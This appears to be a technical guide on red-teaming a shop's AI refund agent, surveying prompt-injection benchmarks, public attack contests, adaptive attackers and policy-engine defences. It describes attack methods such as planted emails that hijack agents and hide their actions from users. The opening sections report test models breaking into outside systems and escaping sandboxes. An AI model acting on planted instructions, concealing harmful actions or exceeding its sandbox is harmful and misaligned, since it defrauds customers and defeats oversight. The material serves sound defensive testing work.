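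These tests were unusually risky because the models had instructions to break into systems and ran without some of their normal safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Testing an agent that answers questions about kettles is much less risky, but a language model playing the dishonest customer also has instructions to obtain something forbidden, so it should have access only to a chat window. The shop could also make the same basic mistake without any hacking, by leaving its test agent connected to the live payment account.

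### Network access, scope and a stop rule

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside firms that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models. By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model, with the access keys kept outside. The firm has to verify this before every evaluation. The shop could try to reach an outside address and the live payment system from inside the test environment, and start the test only if both attempts fail. This is the same idea as guardscope's opening refusal.

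OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, so even a verified barrier may fail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), written for tests of AI in cybersecurity, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. If the test agent holds only a password for a simulated refund tool, it has little to misuse if it escapes.

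The prompt also needs to state the test's limits. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now wants every prompt to specify this, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, as one did in these incidents, the model has to infer what the testers intended.

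Instructions are only partly effective, though. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The Australian guidance likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Impossible tasks add to the danger. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot reach their target tend to look for another way. AISI found that a mistake in some of its prompts had led agents to believe no solution existed within the rules.

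This is awkward for tests of guardrails and authorisation checks, because a good control should make the attacker's goal impossible. The shop can't promise its simulated customer that a refund to card 9023 is possible, but it can limit the number of messages and let the attacking model report failure and finish. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

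Finally, the test needs a stop rule, agreed in advance. The shop might end all sessions if the agent contacts an address that is not on the list, if a real customer's record appears, or if any real money moves. Someone has to watch for these events. AISI shut down every run within an hour of its first alert, but that alert came from general security monitoring, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had introduced live monitoring of tests and was able to resume most of them.

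Automatic monitors can react faster than people. Anthropic built one that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But some of the company's other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the events as not real. A stop rule for the refund agent should therefore depend on network records and the payment ledger, not on the model's explanation.

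## Fixed attack collections and public competitions

Once the shop has isolated its agent and arranged its logs, it needs attacks to run. Most published tests take them from a fixed collection, which anyone can rerun, or from a public competition, which pays people to invent new ones.

### How AgentDojo and InjecAgent build a case

The two best-known collections, both from 2024, test indirect prompt injection, which attacks an agent through planted text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The agent's tools can read and change the data in each simulation, such as emails or account balances.

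A case combines two tasks. The user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The software inserts the attack at a point in the data that an outsider could plausibly control.

Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same simulation. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, giving 144 cases. The workspace adds 240, the travel agency 140 and Slack 105, for a total of 629 cases from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks.

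After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated data for whether the attacker's money moved and whether the agent did what the user asked. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report how often the agent completes user tasks with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The two completion rates show whether a control interferes with honest requests.

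An attack can also fail because the agent isn't capable of carrying it out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also runs the injection tasks as if the user had requested them, to see whether the agent can do them at all.

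Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler procedure in *InjecAgent*. They wrote 17 user requests and 62 attacker instructions with GPT-4's help and combined each request with each instruction to get 1,054 cases. In each case, the agent is given a prepared result containing the attack, as if it had already looked up what the user wanted. The attack succeeds if the agent's next output is a call to the harmful tool. When the goal is to steal data, GPT-4 generates the tool's reply, and the agent must then also send the data to the attacker.

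InjecAgent therefore counts actions that the agent requested, not breaches. It also doesn't measure whether the agent finishes the user's task.

Neither total counts independent attacks. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 27 goals, and its main experiment wrapped every goal in the same message, so a filter that recognises that message could stop nearly all the attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a separate attack for each task and kept only 90 cases. It warns against comparing that number directly with totals produced by pairing every item on one list with every item on another.

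### How researchers use the collections in 2026

In 2024, 24% of InjecAgent's attacks succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4, or 47% when Zhan and colleagues added a stock phrase to each one. Those results are now a poor guide to current models, but researchers still use InjecAgent's test cases and software.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to compare 13 models from six providers. *StepGuard* (2026) used it to test a guard model placed between the agent's proposed call and its execution, measuring both successful attacks and completed tasks. The shop could test its policy engine in the same way.

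AI companies don't all report the same test. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared their published safety documents and found that Meta reported results on AgentDojo, Anthropic on a benchmark from a public competition, and OpenAI on an internal test using known attacks, while Google reported no injection benchmark. Even two AgentDojo scores may not be comparable, because the collection had grown to 949 cases by the time Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used it in *Indirect Prompt Injections*.

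### Why a known collection loses value

Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that AgentDojo should not become a fixed set of attacks, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple defence in which a language model cleans each tool's output before the agent reads it. For an agent based on GPT-4o, this cut attack success on AgentDojo from about 58% to 0%, while the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack fell from 83% to 74%. They concluded that the benchmarks were too weak, and blamed ineffective attacks, software bugs and flawed success measures.

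Developers can also unintentionally fit a defence to a collection by trying several prompts or thresholds and keeping whichever scores best. The resulting control may then be suited to the wording of those attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a clear example from its own work. One detector scored perfectly on a benchmark that its developers had built knowing what the detector measured. When they tested it on fifty new documents, it missed all thirty that contained reworded attacks.

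Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, shows a milder version of the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but more than four times as often on the new cases. The new tasks were also harder, so familiarity with the old attacks may not explain the whole gap. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it kept the tasks from existing benchmarks and rewrote the attacks to suit each defence. The rewritten attacks succeeded more often against many defences that had looked strong.

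A collection may also miss whole kinds of attack. *SoK* sorts prompt injections into six classes and finds only two to four of them in commonly used agent benchmarks. People attacking a live, defended system used a noticeably different mix.

Old collections are still useful for regression testing, where the same cases are rerun after every change to check that nothing has broken. A new failure is informative, but a continued score of zero mainly shows that the agent still stops well-known attacks. The shop could build its own collection by pairing each of 20 ordinary customer requests with each of five forbidden refunds, and checking the test ledger after every one of the 100 runs. It should withhold some of the attack wordings from the people who tune the control.

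### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

Competitions supply attack wordings that no developer has tuned against. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models and caused over 60,000 policy violations. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK's AISI. According to Gray Swan (2025), the prizes totalled $171,800.

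The contest had 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a set of rules and a forbidden goal. In one, a medical clerk's assistant was allowed to open only the current user's records, and participants tried to make it open someone else's. As with the refund to card 9023, only one argument of the tool call would be wrong. Programs checked the tool calls where possible, and language models judged the less clear-cut cases. Participants could appeal these decisions, ultimately to a human judge.

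Participants successfully attacked every model. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 27.1% for planted text and 5.7% for direct conversation. For forbidden actions alone, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The mix of scenarios differed between the two routes, so these figures may overstate the advantage of planted text, but a shop that tests only what customers type would still miss a serious risk.

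The organisers then turned the best attacks into a benchmark. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of scenario and model, 4,700 in all. When they replayed these against 19 models, one attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios.

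This benchmark has also become less useful, despite plans for a private leaderboard to discourage overfitting. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives a near-zero attack success rate against Claude Mythos Preview even after 100 attempts. TechFeed reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had replaced the benchmark because its models had almost saturated it. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% after fifteen. Some of the improvement is probably real, but attacks that beat nearly every agent in early 2025 can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

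### Attacks that the user must not notice

Gray Swan's later contest covered only attacks through planted text. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, unlike in the earlier contest, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

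In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Concealment matters because people usually read an agent's reply, not its log of tool calls. Suppose planted text makes the refund agent send a customer's $120 to card 9023. If the reply mentions that card, she can complain at once and the shop may be able to stop the payment, but if it only confirms that her refund is on its way, she may not notice for a week.

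In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that included concealment. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Seven scenarios used only the code check.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often the agents did something forbidden, because a harmful action usually didn't count if the agent's reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only around half of those passed the check on the reply. The 16% is the relevant figure for an authorisation check, because paying the wrong card is a breach even if the reply discloses it.

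For the contest, Dziemian and colleagues also asked vendors to switch off guardrails that normally run alongside their models, so the results don't measure how well a shop's complete system would resist attacks. A separate competition, built around a payment agent, did include an authorisation check.

Unlike many real attackers, participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind. That seems too strong, because the rates are averages over people of very different ability, and a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

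### Which attacks work on other models

In both Gray Swan contests, attacks carried over from one model to another, but mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the less resistant models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

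Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough against a weaker model, but that an attack has to exploit something fairly basic about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also highlights the one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so a model closely related to the agent's own is a poor choice of reviewer.

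So if the shop borrows attacks, it should prefer ones that have worked against a strong model. Attacks collected on an old or weak model may all fail against the shop's agent without showing much about how safe it is.

The transfer figures are imprecise because they come from only 44 attacks. They also make transfer look more common than it is, since participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next. Attacks didn't always work again on the model they had already succeeded against, though at least half did for the Claude and GPT models. One failed replay is therefore weak evidence that an agent is immune.

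### Attempts and attackers in LLMail-Inject

A persistent attacker can have a high chance of getting through even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence of this. It reports a contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to plant an email that would make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. Unlike the Gray Swan contests, this one added defences around the model, and participants knew which defences they faced.

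In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 emails succeeded, meaning that they reached the assistant, got past the defence and triggered a tool call with exactly the right contents. Many teams still succeeded eventually. In the scenario where they also had to extract a profit forecast from another email, 60% of the teams that tried beat a text classifier guarding GPT-4o-mini. Fewer teams beat a language model acting as judge (32%) or all the defences together (17%).

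Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that teams failed an average of 89 times before their first success against the classifier and 506 times before their first against the language-model judge. Those averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they are not estimates of how many attempts a typical attacker would need. In the second phase, which used improved defences, nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini.

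### What prizes, skill and feedback do to the rates

Prizes influence what people attack and how often. The 2025 challenge rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first, so participants had reason to reuse a winning attack wherever it still worked. Such reuse raises the success rate without revealing new weaknesses. LLMail-Inject gave more credit for difficult levels, which encourages people to make many failed attempts against strong defences and lowers the average success rate.

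Prizes also encourage participants to satisfy the judge, which doesn't always require breaking the agent. One participant in the 2025 challenge had to make an agent break its rule against writing in French, and got it to repeat the word "week-end" a hundred times. The automated judge accepted this, but Zou and colleagues later classed such entries as false positives.

Entrants in an open contest vary widely in skill. Beginners add failed attempts, while a few experts produce many of the successful ones, so the average success rate describes neither group. In the later Gray Swan contest, a single participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

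The way a contest gives feedback affects what counts as an attempt. Participants in the later Gray Swan contest could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The success rate for the 2025 challenge also depends on what is counted. Dividing its successes by its attempts gives about 3.4%, while Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7% per session.

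When participants can choose their targets, they may concentrate on the easy ones or try attacks on a new model that already worked on others. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. The later contest hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most models, and attack success rates showed no clear relation to the number of attackers. This makes the ranking of models more believable than the absolute rates.

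The results for Claude Opus 4.5 depend heavily on the measure used. The last three rows come from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Measure for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded in the later Gray Swan contest | 0.5% |
| Share of scenarios in that contest with at least one success | 35.1% (13 of 37) |
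| Benchmark of strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Same benchmark, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Same benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |

The 0.5% rate is an average over roughly 12,000 attempts by people of mixed ability, many of them presumably trying ideas that could not work. A determined attacker drops those ideas and keeps going. The benchmark resembles this more closely because it starts with strong attacks and allows many tries, although a real attacker might be noticed long before the hundredth try. Multiplying the rate by the number of tries doesn't give the chance of success, because attempts by the same person are related. Before relying on a contest's rate per attempt, the shop should find out which forbidden outcomes anyone achieved and how many tries they took.

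## Attackers that adapt to the system's answers

Contest participants can read an agent's reply and adapt their next attempt to it. A shop can include this in its own tests by letting an attacker, usually a language model, revise its attempt after each refusal. These tests often find weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses.

### The evaluation loop

An adaptive test repeats the same few steps. Suppose the attacker has to get $120 refunded to card 9023. The attacker sends a message, the agent responds, and the test software checks whether any money has moved in the test ledger. If not, the attacker reads the response and revises the attempt. The session ends when the refund reaches card 9023 or the attacker runs out of attempts. The shop has to set the maximum number of attempts (the budget) in advance and use it for every version of the agent, because the same agent will usually look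 weaker after 15 attempts than after five.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this loop. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another that has an ordinary job, such as preparing shipping labels or reviewing expense claims. The attacker can see its earlier attempts, the other model's responses and some feedback from the program that checks for success. It has up to 15 rounds and stops at its first success.

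The model under attack starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, as the shop's agent would if a customer kept opening new chats. This makes attacks easier. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 sessions against models without memory and in 17 of 54 against models that remembered earlier rounds. The shop should therefore let its test attacker open new chats, unless it can stop real customers from doing so.

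Attackers may need very little feedback. In *AutoDojo*, the attacker plants text for an agent to read and learns only how often the text worked, without seeing any replies. A thief could get the same information by counting the payments that arrive.

The number of tries an attacker gets varies widely. *AutoDojo* allows six revisions per attacker goal, while *PIPETTE* allows about 250 attempts per task in its longest searches.

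### What to record

The result depends on the attacker as well as the agent. Besides the usual logs, the version numbers and the attacker's starting knowledge, the shop should therefore record:

- the attacking model, its version, its instructions and the software that runs it
- what the attacker learned after each attempt
- whether each attempt began a new conversation
- every attempt in order, with the agent's reply and the matching log entries
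- the budget, and the number of the attempt that succeeded
- why each unsuccessful session ended, for instance because the attacker used up its budget, refused to continue or met a software fault

The attacker's software belongs on the list because the model's name alone does not fully describe the attacker. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and the attacking teams' success rates still differed by up to 23 percentage points.

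Software faults can also distort the measured success rate. The competition's original records included 838 attacker wins from sessions where the defending team's software had failed. Excluding those sessions lowers the attackers' overall success rate from 23.2% to 19.6%.

The shop should also settle its definition of success before the first session, because a wrong definition ends sessions too early. In the main benchmark, 13 sessions stopped when the live check recorded a success that did not meet the final scoring rule. Those attackers might have succeeded if their sessions had continued, so Jain and colleagues put the total between 108 and 121 successes in 945 sessions.

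Finally, these records contain working attacks, so the shop should limit who can read them.

### How far fixed tests can overstate a defence

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's CAISI, shows how much the choice of attacks can change a result. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK's AISI tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed new attacks on a random selection of simulated office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

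The final tasks were new, so the attacks cannot have worked merely by fitting the tasks used to develop them. They also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking simulations. But CAISI doesn't report how many drafts the red-teamers tried, so it is unclear how much effort an attacker would need to reach 81%. Repeating the same attacks also raised their success rate. The model is now two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

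Jain and colleagues found a similar gap with more recent models. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, with 315 sessions against each defender. Scoring the same sessions after different numbers of rounds gives these attack success rates:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
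| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

If testing had stopped after one round, all three models would have appeared almost perfectly secure. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the last row does not show their upper limit.

Extra attempts could raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, because one of them might succeed by luck. To check this, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the usual 15 attempts but did not let them see their earlier attempts or the system's responses. These attackers succeeded in none of 36 sessions, compared with 13 of 36 for attackers who could see the history. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

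The gap between the first round and the fifteenth is probably larger in this benchmark than in a random set of tasks, because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development partly so that successes could emerge over several rounds. The successes are also not actual breaches, since the models had no real tools and an attack counted as successful if the forbidden decision or information appeared in the model's output.

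Adaptive attacks can also change which defence looks better. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of defences on AgentDojo. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against a stack of four defences and 0.4% of the time against a stack of two. Attacks tailored to each stack succeeded 8.0% of the time against both. With no attack present, the four-defence stack completed only 5.0% of users' tasks, compared with 77.5% for the two-defence stack.

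*AutoDojo* tested ten defences and found some of the largest differences between fixed and adapted attacks among filters that look for injected instructions. One of them, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Other low attack success rates had little to do with the defence. Fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any filter added to that model would have seemed highly effective.

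The same study found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the whole action, and in 54.2% of cases where the user let what the agent read determine the action, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. A shop that tests only precise requests, such as "refund order 311 to my original card", may therefore underestimate how often attacks succeed.

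The best-known evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

### Progent and enforcement outside the model

Those twelve defences mostly tried to make a model recognise or ignore malicious text. A policy engine checks tool calls with code rather than a model, so an attacker who manipulates the agent still has to get the resulting tool call past that check.

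*Progent* (2025) describes an engine of this kind. Its policy is a list of rules for each tool that allow or forbid calls based on their arguments. The engine applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, and may propose changes as the agent reads more. Code compares the old and new rules, and a change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. A change that adds any permission needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance.

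Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently on AgentDojo. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. They compared AgentDojo's standard attack with one they had written by hand to get a forbidden action added to the policy. These are the average success rates over three runs:

| Simulation | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
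|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, but it is much less clear whether it can withstand a determined adaptive attacker. Although their company builds security tools on the same principle, Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and call the result one small-scale data point.

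One reason for doubt is that the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes intended to influence the policy also made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They didn't test it on an agent without Progent, which would have shown whether the attack was strong without the defense. The attack was also a single template that nobody revised in response to failures, which makes it defense-adaptive but not iterative-adaptive in the terms that *PIPETTE* proposes. A real attacker would keep trying, and the failure of one template is poor evidence about whether the next would fail.

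The small model ignored the planted text in every office task even without a defence, so a third of the simulations could not show whether Progent works. Progent made the agent less useful. In the Slack tasks, the share of user requests completed under the standard attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, and an agent that completes fewer requests may also give attackers fewer opportunities.

Results from a small model can also mislead in the other direction. In one scenario from *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacker tries to divert a parcel to another address. Attackers succeeded in all 50 sessions against gpt-oss-20b, but in only one of 45 against the three larger models. The attackers also differed, so the gap may not be due to the defending models alone, but it shows why the shop should test the model it actually uses.

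*AutoDojo* provides better evidence for Progent because its attacker did revise its attempts. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent, which reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts how the agent can use it, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. The attacker could make only six revisions, however, and one that made more might do better against both defences.

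*Progent* considers only attacks through planted text and assumes the user is honest, so these results may not apply to dishonest customers. If a model writes the rules based on a customer's request for a refund to card 9023, the rules may well allow that card. But Progent lets the shop add a fixed rule about cards, which takes priority over the rules a model writes.

A policy engine cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. A customer who falsely claims that a kettle is broken and gets $120 back on the original card has broken none of the shop's coded rules. An adaptive attacker who cannot redirect a refund might try this instead, but a test will record it only if the shop has listed undeserved refunds as a forbidden outcome.

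### CoDA and the quality of the policy

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, separated the question of whether the code enforces the policy from the question of whether the policy is right. The Progent tests combine the two. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which produce a whole draft at once and refine it in steps. At each step, code rules out forbidden tools and arguments, such as a recipient whom the policy does not authorise, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

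The attacker could see what the agent did but not the policy, and had 100 attempts per scenario. When people had checked and corrected the policies over several rounds, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four simulations, on either model tested. When a language model chose the policy based on the user's request, without human review, attackers succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and none of the others.

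The 0% result is unsurprising because if a policy correctly excludes the attacker's goal and the code works, no attack can succeed, however it is worded or often it is tried. The experiment is mainly a useful check that the code works. The 10% result is more relevant to a shop that plans to let a model write its rules. The engine will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one, and an attacker with 100 attempts has a fair chance of finding the mistake. For a refund agent with a few stable rules, having people write and review them is probably worth the effort.

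### Many successes from one attack

Once an adaptive attacker finds an attack that works, it has little reason to look for others. Suppose the shop's test produces 300 refunds to the wrong card, but the attacker got 290 of them by telling the same story in different words. The shop has then learned about far fewer than 300 weaknesses.

*PIPETTE* used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn by trial and error. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained the model to resist one collection or the other and tested each version against three kinds of attack not used in its training.

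They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two methods of training. One rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack, and the other has it imitate correct behaviour. They also tried a third attacker of their own, which earns extra reward for successes that its earlier strategies do not explain. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three test attacks hijacked the trained model:

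| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to both older attackers settling on a few strategies and repeatedly rewording them. Both include measures to encourage variety, but these compare wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

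The numbers are too small to show that a larger collection is harmful. Three of the four differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two tasks. On Llama-8B the collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

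The last column supports a narrower conclusion, that size by itself evidently did no harm and variety may well have helped. PIPETTE's collections were the largest, at 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-8B, and gave the strongest defence every time. But PIPETTE was the researchers' own method, and the collections differed in sampling as well as variety.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found similar repetition in automated attackers that target chat models rather than agents. Near the end of training, between 62% and 92% of their attacks shared a common opening, depending on the set-up and the stage.

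Using several attacking models is one way to get more varied attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single model. They also used three times as many sessions, so some of the gain may come from the extra sessions. Jain and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so two wordings of the same trick counted as different.

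The shop should therefore group its successful attacks by how they worked and report the number of groups beside the number of successes. Someone has to read a sample of the attacks, because software that compares wording can put the same trick in several groups. Grouping also helps with repairs, since a fix should stop every version of an attack and not just the versions in the log.

To check a repair, the shop needs to run the whole attack loop again rather than only replay the saved attacks. Some saved attacks might have failed even without the repair. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same unchanged model, a third of the replays failed. An attacker that can respond to the repaired agent may also find another way in.

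## Testing the same action with and without permission

In a paired test, the tester requests the same action twice, once with permission and once without. The agent passes only if it carries out the permitted request and refuses the other. This helps the tester tell whether a control blocked a refund because the policy forbids it or because the control blocks most refunds, which a count of failed attacks doesn't show.

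### Scoring pairs for the refund agent

Suppose again that a customer has let an assistant handle her orders. The assistant asks the shop's agent to refund $120 for order 311 to card 4417. In one version of the test, the shop's records contain an active authorisation for the assistant. In the other, the customer withdrew it yesterday. The request is identical in both versions, so only the authorisation can justify a different answer.

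These invented results for 100 such pairs, 40 of them with refunds over $100, show how different controls would score:

| Control | Forbidden refunds refused | Permitted refunds paid | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every refund | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Allows every refund | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Blocks every refund over $100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | about 50 | about 50 | about 25 |
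| Reads the authorisation, with some mistakes | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The first three controls ignore the authorisation, so each gets half of the 200 requests right but no complete pairs. A coin toss gets about a quarter of the pairs right, so a score near 25% is weak evidence of judgement. The shop should also report the two separate rates, because a control that is too strict and one that is too lenient can have the same pair score.

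A companion test keeps the user's permission and the action fixed and changes something that should make no difference. *Influence Is Not Authority* moved one necessary detail, such as an account number, from the user's message to a legitimate tool's reply. This made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, it shifted the detection signal more than changing the action to an unauthorised one did.

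The same study also tested AttriGuard, a complete guardrail that uses signals of this kind, on authorised and unauthorised versions of the same cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that AttriGuard was more likely to block an action that lacked permission.

### SudoBench

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs set in a fictional consulting firm with six staff. In 45 of them, a user asks for something that only some roles allow, which tests whether the agent is a confused deputy. In another 45, the request comes from a document written either by a colleague whose identity the software has confirmed or by an outsider. In the last 45, the document's author is always a verified colleague, but the session's list of permissions may or may not cover the action.

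In one pair of tests, a user tells the agent to complete the action items in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list to a member of staff. The software adds a label that shows who wrote the memo and whether the software has verified the author. The agent should send the list if the firm's head of strategy wrote the memo, and refuse if an outside client did.

Siu and colleagues tested ten models with different amounts of this information. The table gives the share of all pairs with each outcome:

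| Information given to the model | Both right | Did neither action | Did both actions | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 34.4% | 55.2% | 4.7% |
| Author label | 20.1% | 34.3% | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| List of permissions | 45.9% | 37.4% | 15.1% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 36.2% | 13.6% | 0.9% |

In an earlier abstract of *SudoBench*, every model got fewer than 16% of pairs right without the information, and scores reached 67% to 73% with it. These figures are best cases. In the full paper, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 64.4% over the three kinds of pair.

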